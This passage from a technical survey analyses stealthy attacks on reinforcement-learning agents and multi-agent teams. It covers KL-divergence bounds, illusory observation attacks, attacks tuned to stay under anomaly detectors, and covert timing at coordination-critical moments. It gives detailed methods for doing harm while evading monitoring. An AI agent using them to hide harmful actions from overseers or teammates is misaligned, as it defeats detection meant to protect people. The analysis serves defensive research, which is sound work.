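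Each substitution adds a fixed amount to the bound, however often the adversary makes others, so using the bound turns the problem into a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. The adversary can rely on the bound because the true rate is never higher. But in this example the bound is almost four times the true rate, so an adversary that uses it may do less harm than the cap allows.

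Russo and Proutiere tested the method on a simulated warehouse that holds up to 35 items and faces random demand, with an adversary that changed the size of the orders. They compared the attack from the linear programme, which chooses substitutions at random, with one that only limited the size of each change. At settings that caused similar losses, the randomised attack took roughly three times as long to detect.

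A third attack used a penalty on divergence but always made the same substitution in the same situation, so it could not trade harm for concealment gradually. Its information rate was around 0.56 nats per step for penalty multipliers below about 12, and zero above that. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, a rate of 0.56 nats per step corresponds to a detection delay of about 16 steps. A randomised attack can reach rates between these two values by varying how often it makes each substitution.

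Their other test was a linear system, whose state is a list of numbers that the controller tries to keep near zero while random noise disturbs them. The adversary adds its own push to the controller's. Here Russo and Proutiere attach the multiplier to the harm, so the adversary minimises

I − w × average squared distance from zero

and a larger w means a more aggressive attack. Suppose the state is a single number that would otherwise be zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A push of size d adds d² to the expected squared distance and d²/2 to the divergence. Looking one step ahead, the push changes the adversary's objective by (½ − w) × d². If w is below ½, it is best not to push at all, and if w is above ½, a bigger push is always better.

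The threshold is lower over many steps because each push also affects later states. It was about 0.373 in a two-dimensional example. As w approached this value, the harm and the information rate increased, and the attack brought the system close to instability. Beyond the threshold, no attack is best, because the adversary can always gain by pushing harder.

Random pushes cause less divergence than fixed pushes with the same effect. In the one-number example, random pushes with a variance of 0.2 add 0.2 to the average squared distance and cause a divergence of 0.009 nats, while a fixed push with the same effect causes 0.1 nats. Russo and Proutiere prove that, below the threshold, the best attack with normally distributed pushes always achieves a better trade-off than the best deterministic attack.

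### Altering what an agent observes

Franzmeyer and colleagues attack a single agent's observations and cap the divergence of the whole sequence of observations and actions, so each altered observation must look plausible and follow from the ones before it. They call such attacks "illusory", and "perfect" if the divergence is zero.

Their simplest example lasts one step. The agent starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or in state 2 with probability 2/3, and then chooses between two actions. The returns that Franzmeyer and colleagues give fit a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, ½ for the right action in state 2, and nothing for a wrong action. Without an attack, the expected return is

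1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × ½ = 1

An adversary without a cap always shows the agent the wrong state, and the return falls to 0. But the agent then sees state 1 in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. To conceal the attack perfectly, the adversary shows the wrong state every time in state 1 but only half the time in state 2. The agent then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × ½ = 1/3, exactly as often as usual. It earns a reward only when it is in state 2 and the adversary leaves the observation alone, so its expected return is

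2/3 × ½ × ½ = 1/6

| How often the adversary misleads the agent in state 2 | How often the agent sees state 1 | Expected return | KL(normal‖attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 75% | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.057 nats |
| 100% | 2/3 | 0 | 0.231 nats |

The adversary can do five sixths of the possible harm without any divergence. In the example with the forbidden state, zero divergence meant zero harm because the supervisor saw the true outcome. Here the adversary controls everything the agent sees, so it can make the observations misrepresent the world without changing how often each one appears. The attack also depends on the agent not seeing its reward, because otherwise the agent would notice that it earned nothing when it expected 2 points.

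For larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues adjust the multiplier during training. It rises while the divergence is above the cap and falls while it is below. (Their printed formula subtracts the penalty from the reward that the adversary minimises, which would encourage divergence and is probably a misprint.)

The tests used four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), holding a pendulum upright, and moving a one-legged body (Hopper) and a two-legged body (HalfCheetah) forwards. The agent's detector learned the normal dynamics, and its threshold was set to flag 3% of normal episodes. The baseline attack limited only the size of each alteration. Each cell gives the agent's reward, with the detection rate in brackets.

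| Task | No attack | Size-limited attack | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The learned illusory attack had the same size limit as the comparison attack. It did about a third less harm on three of the tasks and almost as much on CartPole, and the detector hardly ever caught it. The perfect attack shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position and then simulates what would normally follow. It had no size limit, which may be why it did more harm than the learned attack on Pendulum, but on Hopper it did only 16% as much harm as the comparison attack.

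Under a stricter size limit, with alterations at most a quarter as large, the detector still caught the rival attack in 76% to 100% of episodes. This supports Russo and Proutiere's objection that a small alteration is not necessarily hard to detect.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also calculated scores adjusted for detection, giving the adversary zero for any episode the detector flagged. The size-limited attack then scored close to zero, and the learned illusory attack had the highest average score. This adjustment assumes the alarm comes in time to prevent all the harm. In CartPole, which gives one point per step, the size-limited attack brought the pole down after about nine steps, so a real alarm might have come too late.

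The low detection rates in these four tasks are weaker evidence than they look. The learned attack limited the squared difference between each observation it showed and the one that normal dynamics would have produced, rather than the KL divergence. A small squared difference does not guarantee a small divergence, so we can't assume that the limit a small divergence places on every detector applies to this attack.

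Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the limit to this detector's sensitivity, and a different detector might catch more attacks. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 0% of attacked episodes but 3% of normal ones, so the attacked episodes looked more regular than the normal ones. A two-sided test might have caught them.

### Can people see the difference?

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten university students who did not know the purpose of the study. The students first watched a normal example of each task. They then said whether each of 42 clips showed the same system as the example.

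| Clip | Share that students judged to be a different system |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% |
| Illusory attack | 32.4% |
| Size-limited attack | 81.4% |
| Another size-limited attack (CartPole only) | 83.3% |

The students easily noticed both size-limited attacks but were no more likely to suspect the illusory clips than the normal ones. The study is too small to establish that people cannot tell illusory clips from normal ones. The percentages in the first three rows fit 108 answers per row, which would mean nine students, not ten. If the answers are independent, the true suspicion rate for illusory clips could be anywhere from about 14 percentage points below the rate for normal clips to 11 points above it. The students also rejected a third of the normal clips, so they were poor detectors, and some clips lasted only ten frames.

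### What changes in a team

The trade-off between harm and divergence should have a similar shape for a compromised teammate. If the teammate's normal behaviour is partly random and sometimes includes the harmful actions, the attacker can do a little harm with very little divergence. Interfering at random requires less divergence than interfering in a fixed way. The attacker also benefits from saving divergence for moments that affect what happens next.

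How much harm an adversary can conceal depends on which channel it attacks and what the teammates can see. Suppose a teammate watches the agent in the one-step example, which normally always takes the right action. Under the perfect illusory attack, the agent takes the wrong action in two thirds of episodes. A teammate that sees the true state can recognise the attack the first time this happens, but one that sees only the action cannot detect it, because both actions are exactly as frequent as usual. An attack that is perfectly concealed from the misled agent is therefore not necessarily concealed from its teammates.

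The results on altered commands differ from the team case in two ways, which have opposite effects on detection. The controller knows which command it chose, while a teammate can only predict what the agent would normally do, so deviations are harder to detect in the team case. But a teammate often sees the agent's actual action, while the controller cannot see the substituted command. A teammate may therefore easily distinguish two commands that the controller struggles to tell apart because they lead to almost the same next state.

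The deceived supervisor is closer to a teammate, because it compares the agent's behaviour with what it expects and the agent controls its own actions. However, the supervisor knows the expected policy exactly. A teammate has to allow for errors in its prediction, so the adversary can diverge further without being detected.

The adversary also needs to limit the divergence seen by every teammate that could raise the alarm, because a limit on what one teammate sees does not limit what another sees. The teammate with the clearest view will usually restrict the adversary most.

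## How much harm can a compromised teammate do while avoiding detection?

Kazari and colleagues' 2023 detector flags a teammate whose normality score falls below a threshold. They tested it against an adversary that knows every teammate's predictions and thresholds. On three of the four tasks, the adversary had to do less harm to stay hidden. In the fourth, level-based foraging, it did as much harm as an adversary that ignored the detector, and the other agents caught it in only about a fifth of episodes.

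### An attack planned around the detector

The adversary minimises the team's expected discounted reward, subject to a condition for every teammate i and every step t:

expected cₜ ≥ βᵢ

Here cₜ is the compromised agent's normality score according to teammate i, and βᵢ is i's threshold. Kazari and colleagues call an attack that meets this condition "expectedly undetectable".

The condition is difficult to optimise because the score is an average over several steps, so whether the adversary can afford an unusual action depends on what it did before. Kazari and colleagues replaced it with one condition per teammate on the discounted sum of the single-step scores z:

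expected Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × zₜ ≥ βᵢ / (1 − γ), summed over all steps

The discount weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ), so the new condition requires the discounted average of the step scores to be at least βᵢ.

Every attack that meets the original condition also meets the relaxed one. If the expected average over every window is at least βᵢ, so is the expected average from the first step to any later step, because those steps can be divided into windows. The discounted average is a weighted average of these running averages, so it is also at least βᵢ. The relaxed condition therefore allows a larger set of attacks, and the worst attack in that set does at least as much harm as the worst expectedly undetectable one.

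Some attacks in the larger set would fail immediately. In the three-action example, teammates predict A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of −0.68 and a discount factor of 0.9, an adversary could play C four times and then A for ever. Its discounted average is −0.669, which meets the relaxed condition, but its normality score after the first step is −1.95, which sets off the alarm. The relaxed optimum may therefore overstate how much harm a hidden adversary can do, which is safer for a defender than understating it.

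### The price of an unusual action

To solve the relaxed problem, Kazari and colleagues turn the conditions into penalties. At each step the adversary receives

r = −(team reward) + Σ λᵢ × zᵢ, summed over the teammates

where zᵢ is the step's score according to teammate i. The multiplier λᵢ sets how much harm the adversary demands in return for lowering that score.

On the StarCraft map MMM, nine teammates watch the compromised unit. Suppose all nine give its most likely action a probability of 0.7 and some other action a probability of 0.0001, so that the unlikely action scores −8.9. If every λᵢ is 0.025, the adversary's penalty for taking that action is 9 × 0.025 × 8.9, or about 2 points. The adversary benefits only if the action lowers the team's rewards by more than that, in a game where a winning team earns about 20. With a multiplier of 0.015, the penalty falls to 1.2 points. In the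 experiments, that multiplier did little to hide the attack, which the detector still caught in fewer than 10 steps on average.

In theory, the adversary finds the right multipliers by adjusting them between rounds of training, much as Franzmeyer and colleagues did. In their experiments, Kazari and colleagues instead chose several sets of multipliers by hand, trained one attack with each set for 20,000 episodes, and measured how often the detector caught each attack.

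They describe the cautious adversary as staying close to the agent's original policy, but the penalty favours predictable actions, so a very cautious adversary would become more predictable than the agent it replaced. It also has no reason to randomise, because with fixed multipliers, one action in each situation is at least as good as any mixture. In single-agent attacks that limit KL divergence, by contrast, random interference is harder to detect.

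### What the relaxed problem guarantees

Kazari and colleagues conclude that a defender who solves the relaxed problem knows the most harm that any expectedly undetectable attack can do. This follows from the argument above, but such an attack may still set off the alarm often, because the alarm depends on the score in a particular episode and the condition limits only the average over episodes.

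Suppose a detector in the three-action example checks the normality score once, after 25 steps, with a threshold of −0.68, which flags about 5% of normal episodes. The attack with extra Cs has an expected score of −0.834, below the threshold, but an adversary that uses it on a random 60% of steps has an expected score just above −0.68 and so meets the condition for being undetectable. The score in any one episode is about as likely to be below its average as above it, so the detector still catches this attack about half the time. A detector that checked at every step would catch it more often.

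The condition also excludes some attacks that rarely cause an alarm. Suppose an adversary leaves the agent alone in 95% of episodes, and in the rest makes it repeat an action with a predicted probability of 0.0001. The detector flags only about 10% of all episodes, but the attacked episodes score so low that they bring the expected score down to about −0.87. The relaxed optimum puts no limit on the harm from attacks like this one, so a defender who cares about the alarm rate would need a condition on that rate.

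Reinforcement learning also may not find the most harmful policy, so the damage a trained attack does under a given limit is only a lower bound on the maximum. A certificate requires an upper bound. The penalised problem would provide one for any choice of multipliers, but only if the defender could solve it exactly or bound its optimal value from above. The trained attacks are therefore a demanding test of the detector, but they do not rule out a stronger attack.

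### The measured trade-off

Kazari and colleagues plotted the team's performance against the detection rate, with the false positive rate held fixed. They measured performance by win rate in StarCraft and by total reward in the other two tasks. They then scaled it so that 1 is the normal level and 0 is the level under the attack trained with all multipliers at zero, so that it ignores the detector.

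On both StarCraft maps and in predator-prey, the attacks that the detector caught less often also did less harm. The exact shape of the StarCraft curves depends on the use of win rate to measure harm, since an attack that halves the team's reward can make it lose every game.

The best time to start an attack also depended on how cautious it was. On the MMM map, starting later delayed detection of the openly harmful attack but sped up detection of a cautious attack, with multipliers averaging 0.025. Kazari and colleagues explain that normality scores are highest at the start of an episode and that the cautious attack hardly lowered them, so starting early left the adversary a larger margin before the alarm.

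Foraging was an exception to the pattern. One attack had the full impact, reducing scaled performance to 0, with a detection rate of about 0.2. The attack that ignored the detector did the same harm but was much easier to detect, so most of the behaviour that made it easy to detect must have added nothing to the harm.

Kazari and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that different agents' observations are weakly correlated. If a forager cannot see which food its teammate is heading for, many different moves by the teammate look equally plausible.

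The other is that some tasks require the agents to cooperate in a very specific way, so a small change in one policy can ruin the result. Suppose a food item needs two agents beside it, and the compromised agent walks up normally but moves away just before the item would come loose. If moving away is a hundred times less probable than the most likely action, it scores −4.6. Doing this once every 20 steps lowers the average score by only 0.23, but the team never collects the item.

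The experiments do not show which explanation is correct, which matters for the defence. If poor observation is the cause, the behaviour may diverge greatly from normal, and a teammate with a better view could detect it, but if the task is fragile, there may be little divergence to detect. Retraining the predictors with access to the full state would help distinguish the two explanations. A two-sided test would also help, in case the attack escaped detection by being too predictable.

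### An adversary with partial control

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, limit the adversary's control instead of its score. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who designed the StarCraft attacks on teammates' responses.) At each step, the compromised agent follows the adversary with probability ε and its own normal policy otherwise. This could describe a hijacked agent that resists, or an adversary that holds back to avoid attention. The agent's actual behaviour is a mixture:

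mixed(a) = (1 − ε) × normal(a) + ε × adversary(a)

Liu and colleagues note that the total variation between normal and mixed behaviour is at most ε. A limit on KL divergence follows just as directly. The mixed probability of every action is at least (1 − ε) times its normal probability, so the ratio normal(a) / mixed(a) never exceeds 1 / (1 − ε). KL(normal‖mixed) is the average logarithm of that ratio, and therefore

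KL(normal‖mixed) ≤ −ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.105 nats per step, whatever the adversary does with its turns. The limit adds up over an episode and covers every teammate.

The detection rate has an upper limit because the adversary's turns come at random. An episode in which the adversary gets no turns is exactly like a normal one, so the detector flags it at the false positive rate. The last column of this table shows the limit, which a detector would reach if it caught every episode in which the adversary got at least one turn.

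| Share of steps under the adversary's control (ε) | Limit on KL(normal‖mixed) over 25 steps | Chance of no adversarial step in 25 | Highest possible detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025 nats | 98% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.25 nats | 78% | 26% |
| 5% | 1.28 nats | 28% | 74% |
| 10% | 2.63 nats | 7% | 93% |

An adversary with 10% control therefore cannot be sure of staying hidden, even in a short episode. How close the divergence comes to the ceiling depends on which actions the adversary chooses. If it always plays C in the three-action example, KL(normal‖mixed) is only 0.031 nats per step. If it always plays an action that the agent never normally takes, KL(normal‖mixed) reaches the ceiling of 0.105 nats per step. Partial control puts no limit on KL(mixed‖normal), which is infinite in this case.

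Liu and colleagues also bound the harm. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the expected discounted reward of the agent under attack changes by at most 2ε / (1 − γ)². The bound confirms that an attacker with no control (ε = 0) does no harm, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of 2,000, while the highest possible total is 100. At that γ, the bound is below 100 only when ε is below 0.005.

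The experiments used RoboSumo, a simulated contest between two legged robots, so they measure harm to an opponent rather than a teammate. In one comparison, an adversary with 20% control won as often as one with full control, but the other robot's observations stayed much closer to normal. In three versions of the game, the shift in observations was also smaller at 30% and 70% control than at 100%. The next table gives the attacker's score against an opponent with no special defence, counting a tie as half a win.

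| Share of steps under the adversary's control | Attacker's score | Limit on KL(normal‖mixed) per step |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.36 nats |
| 70% | 0.78 | 1.20 nats |
| 100% | 0.90 | none |

If the robots are otherwise evenly matched, a normal score would be 0.5. On that assumption, 30% control achieves a little under a quarter of the gain from full control, and 70% control achieves 70% of it.

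Liu and colleagues compared distributions of observations and looked at the robots' movements, but did not run a detector. They argue that actions are often private in decentralised systems, so an observer may have only the visible states as evidence. A teammate that also sees actions has a better chance of detecting the attack. At 30% control, the divergence can reach 3.6 nats over ten steps, enough to make detection nearly certain if the adversary's actions are unusual.

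Partial control also differs from the caution that Kazari and colleagues trained into their adversary. A partially controlled agent acts for the adversary at random moments, many of which do not matter. An adversary that interferes equally often but chooses its moments can do at least as much harm. But the KL limit does not protect it from detection, because it has complete control at the moments it chooses.

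### What recent papers count as stealth

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure stealth by the size of the change to an agent's observations and by how well the 2023 detector recognises the attack. At every step, their attack, AdapAM, picks one agent and a harmful action for it, then alters that agent's observation so that it takes the action. AdapAM has no access to the agents' networks, so it finds the alteration using substitute networks trained to imitate them. The adversary must be able to alter any team member's observations, since the target can change at each step.

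Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with four other attacks in eight environments. The table shows the results for one environment, a StarCraft battle with eight marines a side, in which the team normally earns 20. A lower F1 score for the detector means the attack is harder to recognise.

| Attack | Team reward | Size of perturbation | Detector's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | 9.57 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
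| Random noise in every agent's observations | 11.08 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| AMCA, which looks for the most important agents | 12.36 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial minority influence (Li and colleagues) | 13.30 | none, controls actions | 0.77 |
| Two-step observation attack (Lin and colleagues) | 14.56 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

AdapAM had the smallest perturbations and the lowest detection F1 score in all eight environments, and did the most harm in six of them. Noise in every agent's observations did more harm in the two largest StarCraft battles, but it was easy to detect, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.91.

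An F1 score is hard to translate into a chance of detection because it also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. It is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. A detector that catches 60% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal episodes has an F1 score of 0.73 if half the episodes are attacked, but 0.29 if there are fifty normal episodes for each attack. Chen and colleagues do not report the threshold or the share of attacked cases. If that share was one half, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67, which is higher than the real detector's score against AdapAM in six of the eight environments.

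The training reward for AdapAM contains only the harm to the team, with no penalty for being detected, so the detector's low F1 scores against it are a by-product. The scores may be low because AdapAM switches targets. The normality score averages over one agent's actions, and an attack that moves around the team leaves each agent normal most of the time. An attack spread evenly over 27 marines would reach each of them on fewer than 4% of steps. This would explain why, in the two largest battles, F1 fell to 0.39 and 0.36 against AdapAM, from 0.57 or more elsewhere, but fell only slightly, to 0.61 and 0.62, against the attack on one fixed agent. A detector that added up the evidence across the team might do better.

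The two measures rank the other attacks differently. In every environment, the two-step attack by Lin and colleagues used smaller perturbations than AMCA, but the detector recognised it more easily.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead counts an attack as stealthy if the team's reward does not fall. The team must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit, and the adversary tries to raise that cost. For each compromised agent, the adversary looks for an action that would be dangerous even if the healthy agents responded in the most helpful way, then slightly alters the agent's observation to make it take that action. In one test, six agents used simulated robotic hands to turn an object, and the adversary altered one agent's observations. The table gives the results for four training methods.

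| Training method | Normal reward | Reward under attack | Normal safety cost | Safety cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 530.2 | 66.1 | 106.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 619.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 640.0 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 544.0 | 26.9 | 35.3 |

The safety cost rose for every method and the reward did not fall for any of them, so someone who monitored only the reward would see nothing wrong. The small increases in reward are well within the normal variation of the results, but a real increase would not be surprising, because safety limits often slow a team down.

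These experiments included no teammate that watched the compromised agent's actions to detect an attack, so they do not show whether one would notice. They do provide another example of divergence without damage. An attack that pushed the compromised agents' actions as far as possible from normal caused no safety cost in the team trained with MAPPO-Lag, even with three agents compromised.

The definitions of stealth conflict because they apply to different stages of the attack. An altered observation leads to an altered action, which changes the state of the world and therefore the reward. A small change at one stage can cause a large one at the next.

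| What the attacker keeps small | Who might notice a large change | What can still go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the observation | a monitor on the agent's inputs | a tiny change tips the agent into a harmful action |
| F1 score of an action detector | teammates that can see the agent's actions | the agent does something ordinary at the wrong moment |
| Shift in visible states | an observer who can see positions but not actions | a slight change in position ruins a joint task |
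| Loss of reward | anyone who keeps track of the team's results | the team finishes its task dangerously |

Suppose an adversary alters a few pixels in a warehouse robot's camera image, and the robot cuts through an area where people walk. Deliveries arrive slightly earlier than usual. The attack is stealthy when measured by the size of the perturbation or by the reward, but if the other robots gave the detour a probability of 99% and the short cut 1%, each short cut scores −4.6. Another compromised robot might block a busy aisle by waiting in one of two bays that it normally uses equally often. Its teammates would not find its choice of bay unusual, but the team would make fewer deliveries.

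The first two rows of the table would be easier to compare if the altered observations were measured by their divergence instead of their size. If the agent's whole record of observations and actions diverges little from normal, so do its actions alone. But as with the perfect illusory attack, this limit does not apply to a teammate that can also see the true situation.

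## Does serious harm always require a large divergence?

In level-based foraging, one attack did as much harm as an attack that ignored the detector, yet it rarely set off the alarm. If everyone can see the full state of the world, any loss of reward still implies a minimum divergence. That minimum can be tiny, and its size depends mainly on how much reward the team can lose from a single action.

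### From a loss to a minimum divergence

As long as the teammates keep acting as they were trained to, they are part of the compromised agent's environment. The agent's action value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the team can expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy.

The performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, expresses the gap in value between two policies through these action values. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) derives it step by step. In any state, the gap between the normal policy π and the attacked policy ρ has two parts. One is the difference that the choice of action makes now, and the other is γ times the gap in the next state. Expanding the second part repeatedly leaves a sum of differences with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. The weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ), so

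V(π) − V(ρ) = 1 / (1 − γ) × average over states of Σ (π(a | s) − ρ(a | s)) × Q(s, a)

The average covers the states the normal agent visits, with less weight on later states. Q is calculated on the assumption that the adversary makes all later choices.

If no action value exceeds Qmax in absolute size, the sum over actions is at most 2 × Qmax × the total variation between the two policies in that state. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2). The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the loss ΔV satisfies

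ΔV ≤ Qmax / (1 − γ) × √(2 × average KL)

and therefore

average KL per step ≥ (1 − γ)² × ΔV² / (2 × Qmax²)

Here KL means KL(normal‖attacked). Swapping the two policies gives the same floor for KL(attacked‖normal), averaged over the states that arise under attack.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the same ideas to keep training safe. It limits how much each update can change the policy in KL divergence, which limits the damage the update can do. The paper also proves a corresponding bound for safety costs, so an attack that raises a safety cost without lowering the reward still requires a minimum divergence.

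### The constant in Proposition 3.2

Kazari and Dán state a floor of this kind as Proposition 3.2. For any two policies ρ₁ and ρ₂ of the compromised agent, with values V₁ and V₂ and observable states, they give

average KL(ρ₁‖ρ₂) ≥ (1 − γ)² / 2 × (V₁ − V₂)²

The paper assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so an action value can be as large as 1 / (1 − γ). Using this value as Qmax in the floor derived above gives (1 − γ)⁴ / 2. The printed floor, (1 − γ)² / 2, is too high by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

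The discrepancy arises in the appendix, where the proof cites the lemma from *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) but omits its factor of 1 / (1 − γ). A version without the factor exists, for example in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025), but it applies to the average reward per step instead of the discounted sum.

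A small example confirms the problem. An agent earns +1 per step until it makes an irreversible move, and −1 per step for ever after. One policy always stays, and the other has a 10% chance of leaving at each step. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 10 and the second 0.53, a gap of about 9.5. KL(stay‖leave) is −ln(0.9), or 0.105 nats per step. The printed floor would be 0.45 nats, more than four times the true divergence, while the corrected floor is 0.0045 nats.

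The printed constant is correct if the values, not just the rewards, lie between −1 and 1. It is also correct if divergence is measured as in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), which compares how often two policies produce each combination of state and action, and so also counts the time spent in the bad state. In the example, that divergence is 0.75 nats, well above 0.45.

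Kazari and Dán use the proposition to argue that attacks of different severity look different to teammates. The corrected version still rules out identical behaviour but guarantees a much smaller difference. Their Proposition 3.3, on the diversity of the attacks used in training, needs the same correction.

### How weak the floor is

At γ = 0.99, an attack that costs the team half of Qmax needs an average divergence of only

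0.01² × 0.5² / 2 = 0.0000125 nats per step

At that rate, the divergence would take 80,000 steps to reach one nat. After 100 steps it would be 0.00125 nats, and no detector with a 5% false positive rate could catch more than about 6% of attacks. Achiam and colleagues encountered the same weakness in training. For discount factors close to 1, their guarantee allowed only very small training steps, so they used a looser limit in practice.

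The floor is a lower bound, so an attack with that little divergence may not exist. In the stay-or-leave example with γ = 0.99, the adversary has to leave with a probability of 0.34% per step to make the team lose half of Qmax. The resulting divergence is 0.0034 nats per step, 270 times the floor. The floor is so low because the derivation allows for the team's entire future reward to be at risk at every step.

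Comparing whole episodes avoids this. If the total reward of an episode always lies within a range of width R, the expected loss is at most R times the total variation between normal and attacked episodes. By Pinsker's inequality,

cumulative KL ≥ 2 × (ΔV / R)²

An attack that costs a quarter of the range therefore needs at least 0.125 nats, however long the episode lasts.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained stronger results by comparing whole episodes. They ask how much reward a program that learns by imitating an expert loses when its behaviour differs slightly from the expert's. Their bounds hold for any pair of policies, so they also apply when the imitator is replaced by a compromised agent.

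Suppose first that the normal agent always takes the same action in a given situation. Foster and colleagues show that the loss is then at most R times the probability that the other agent deviates at least once in an episode. A teammate that sees the full state and predicts perfectly would notice every deviation and never raise a false alarm. An attack that causes a loss of 30% of the range R would therefore be detected in at least 30% of episodes.

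Normal randomness gives an adversary cover. For a small divergence D between whole episodes, Foster and colleagues show that the loss is at most about

√(6 × σ² × D)

plus a smaller term proportional to D, apart from a logarithmic factor. They measure D by the squared Hellinger distance, which never exceeds the KL divergence. The variance σ² measures how much the agent's own random choices normally affect the team's reward. It is the expected sum, over the episode, of the squared difference between the value of the chosen action and the average value of the agent's choices in that state. An agent that picks at random between two equally good routes has a σ² of zero, so this randomness does little to hide harm. An agent that normally gambles with the team's reward offers much more cover.

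### Harm that grows with the square root of time

The square-root pattern arises because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in behaviour. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) uses this relationship for policies that vary smoothly with their parameters. In the three-action example, with predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, moving a small probability δ from A to C causes a divergence of about 5.7 × δ² nats per step.

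Suppose the team loses one point for each extra C, which has no later effect. Over T steps, the loss is δ × T and the divergence is about 5.7 × δ² × T. To keep the total divergence at 0.1 nats, an adversary must make δ proportional to 1/√T, so the total loss grows in proportion to √T. The team can lose about 1.3 points in 100 steps and 13 points in 10,000. The loss per step falls towards zero as T increases.

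Foster and colleagues' result gives the same growth for more general tasks. If no single action can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount μ, then σ² is at most μ² × T, so a fixed divergence allows a loss of order √T. If one action can change everything that follows, σ² can be as large as T², and the loss can be of order T.

Researchers who study covert communication, or how to transmit without being noticed, call the first pattern the square-root law. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) established it for channels with normally distributed noise, by adding up the divergence over the transmission and approximating it for weak signals. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) extends it to hiding extra jobs in another person's queue. If the observer watches n busy periods, the number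 of hidden jobs can grow no faster than √n without becoming reliably detectable.

The exceptions to the law also apply to teams. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the law on the condition that no mixture of the sender's signals looks exactly like silence. In a team, the exception arises when an adversary can mix harmful actions so that they look exactly like normal behaviour, as in the perfect illusory attack. This mixture adds no divergence, so the harm can grow in proportion to time.

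*Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) notes that the law may also fail if the observer is unsure how the noise normally behaves. A teammate with a learned predictor is in a similar position. If it must tolerate an error of one percentage point in the probability of C, an adversary can add one extra C every 100 steps indefinitely.

### Irreversible moves

The square-root relation assumes that losses do not compound. Suppose instead that the agent chooses a route at the start of an episode, and the wrong route costs the team one point on every step. The agent normally takes the wrong route 10% of the time. An adversary that raises this to 28% causes a divergence of 0.098 nats, all on the first step, and increases the expected loss by 18% of what the wrong route costs over a whole episode.

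| Steps in the episode | Loss from extra Cs (about 0.1 nats) | Loss from the wrong route (about 0.1 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 points | 18 points |
| 10,000 | 13 points | 1,800 points |
| 1,000,000 | 132 points | 180,000 points |

The second attack is close to the limit. The floor for whole episodes implies that no attack with this divergence can take more than about 22% of what is at stake.

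Irreversible moves also make detection less useful. In the stay-or-leave example, the normal agent never leaves, so a teammate that sees the agent leave can be certain of the attack. Until then, each step on which the agent stays is weak evidence that it is normal. The teammate can be certain only once the damage is done, and shutting the agent out afterwards does not recover the lost reward.

Such compounding does not always happen. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, using episodes of different lengths. As episodes got longer, the loss as a share of the possible reward stayed the same or fell slightly. However, an adversary, unlike an imitator that errs by accident, can look for the few moments when a mistake is permanent.

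### Coordination-critical moments

In a team, an action can be decisive because a teammate is relying on it at that moment. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, call these moments "coordination-critical". Their examples are replanning, handing over a task, changing roles, and deciding who gives way when paths cross. They argue that small disruptions at such times can make a team of drones fail even though every drone seems to be working. Their paper takes a position and reports no experiments, but a simple calculation shows why timing matters.

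Suppose two drones approach the same narrow corridor, and one must give way. Its teammate predicts a 95% chance that it will give way and a 1% chance that it will fly straight on. The adversary makes it fly on, and the drones collide. That action scores −4.6, which lowers a normality score averaged over 100 steps by less than 0.05. In the three-action example, that average normally fluctuates by about 0.07, so the drop caused by the collision would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

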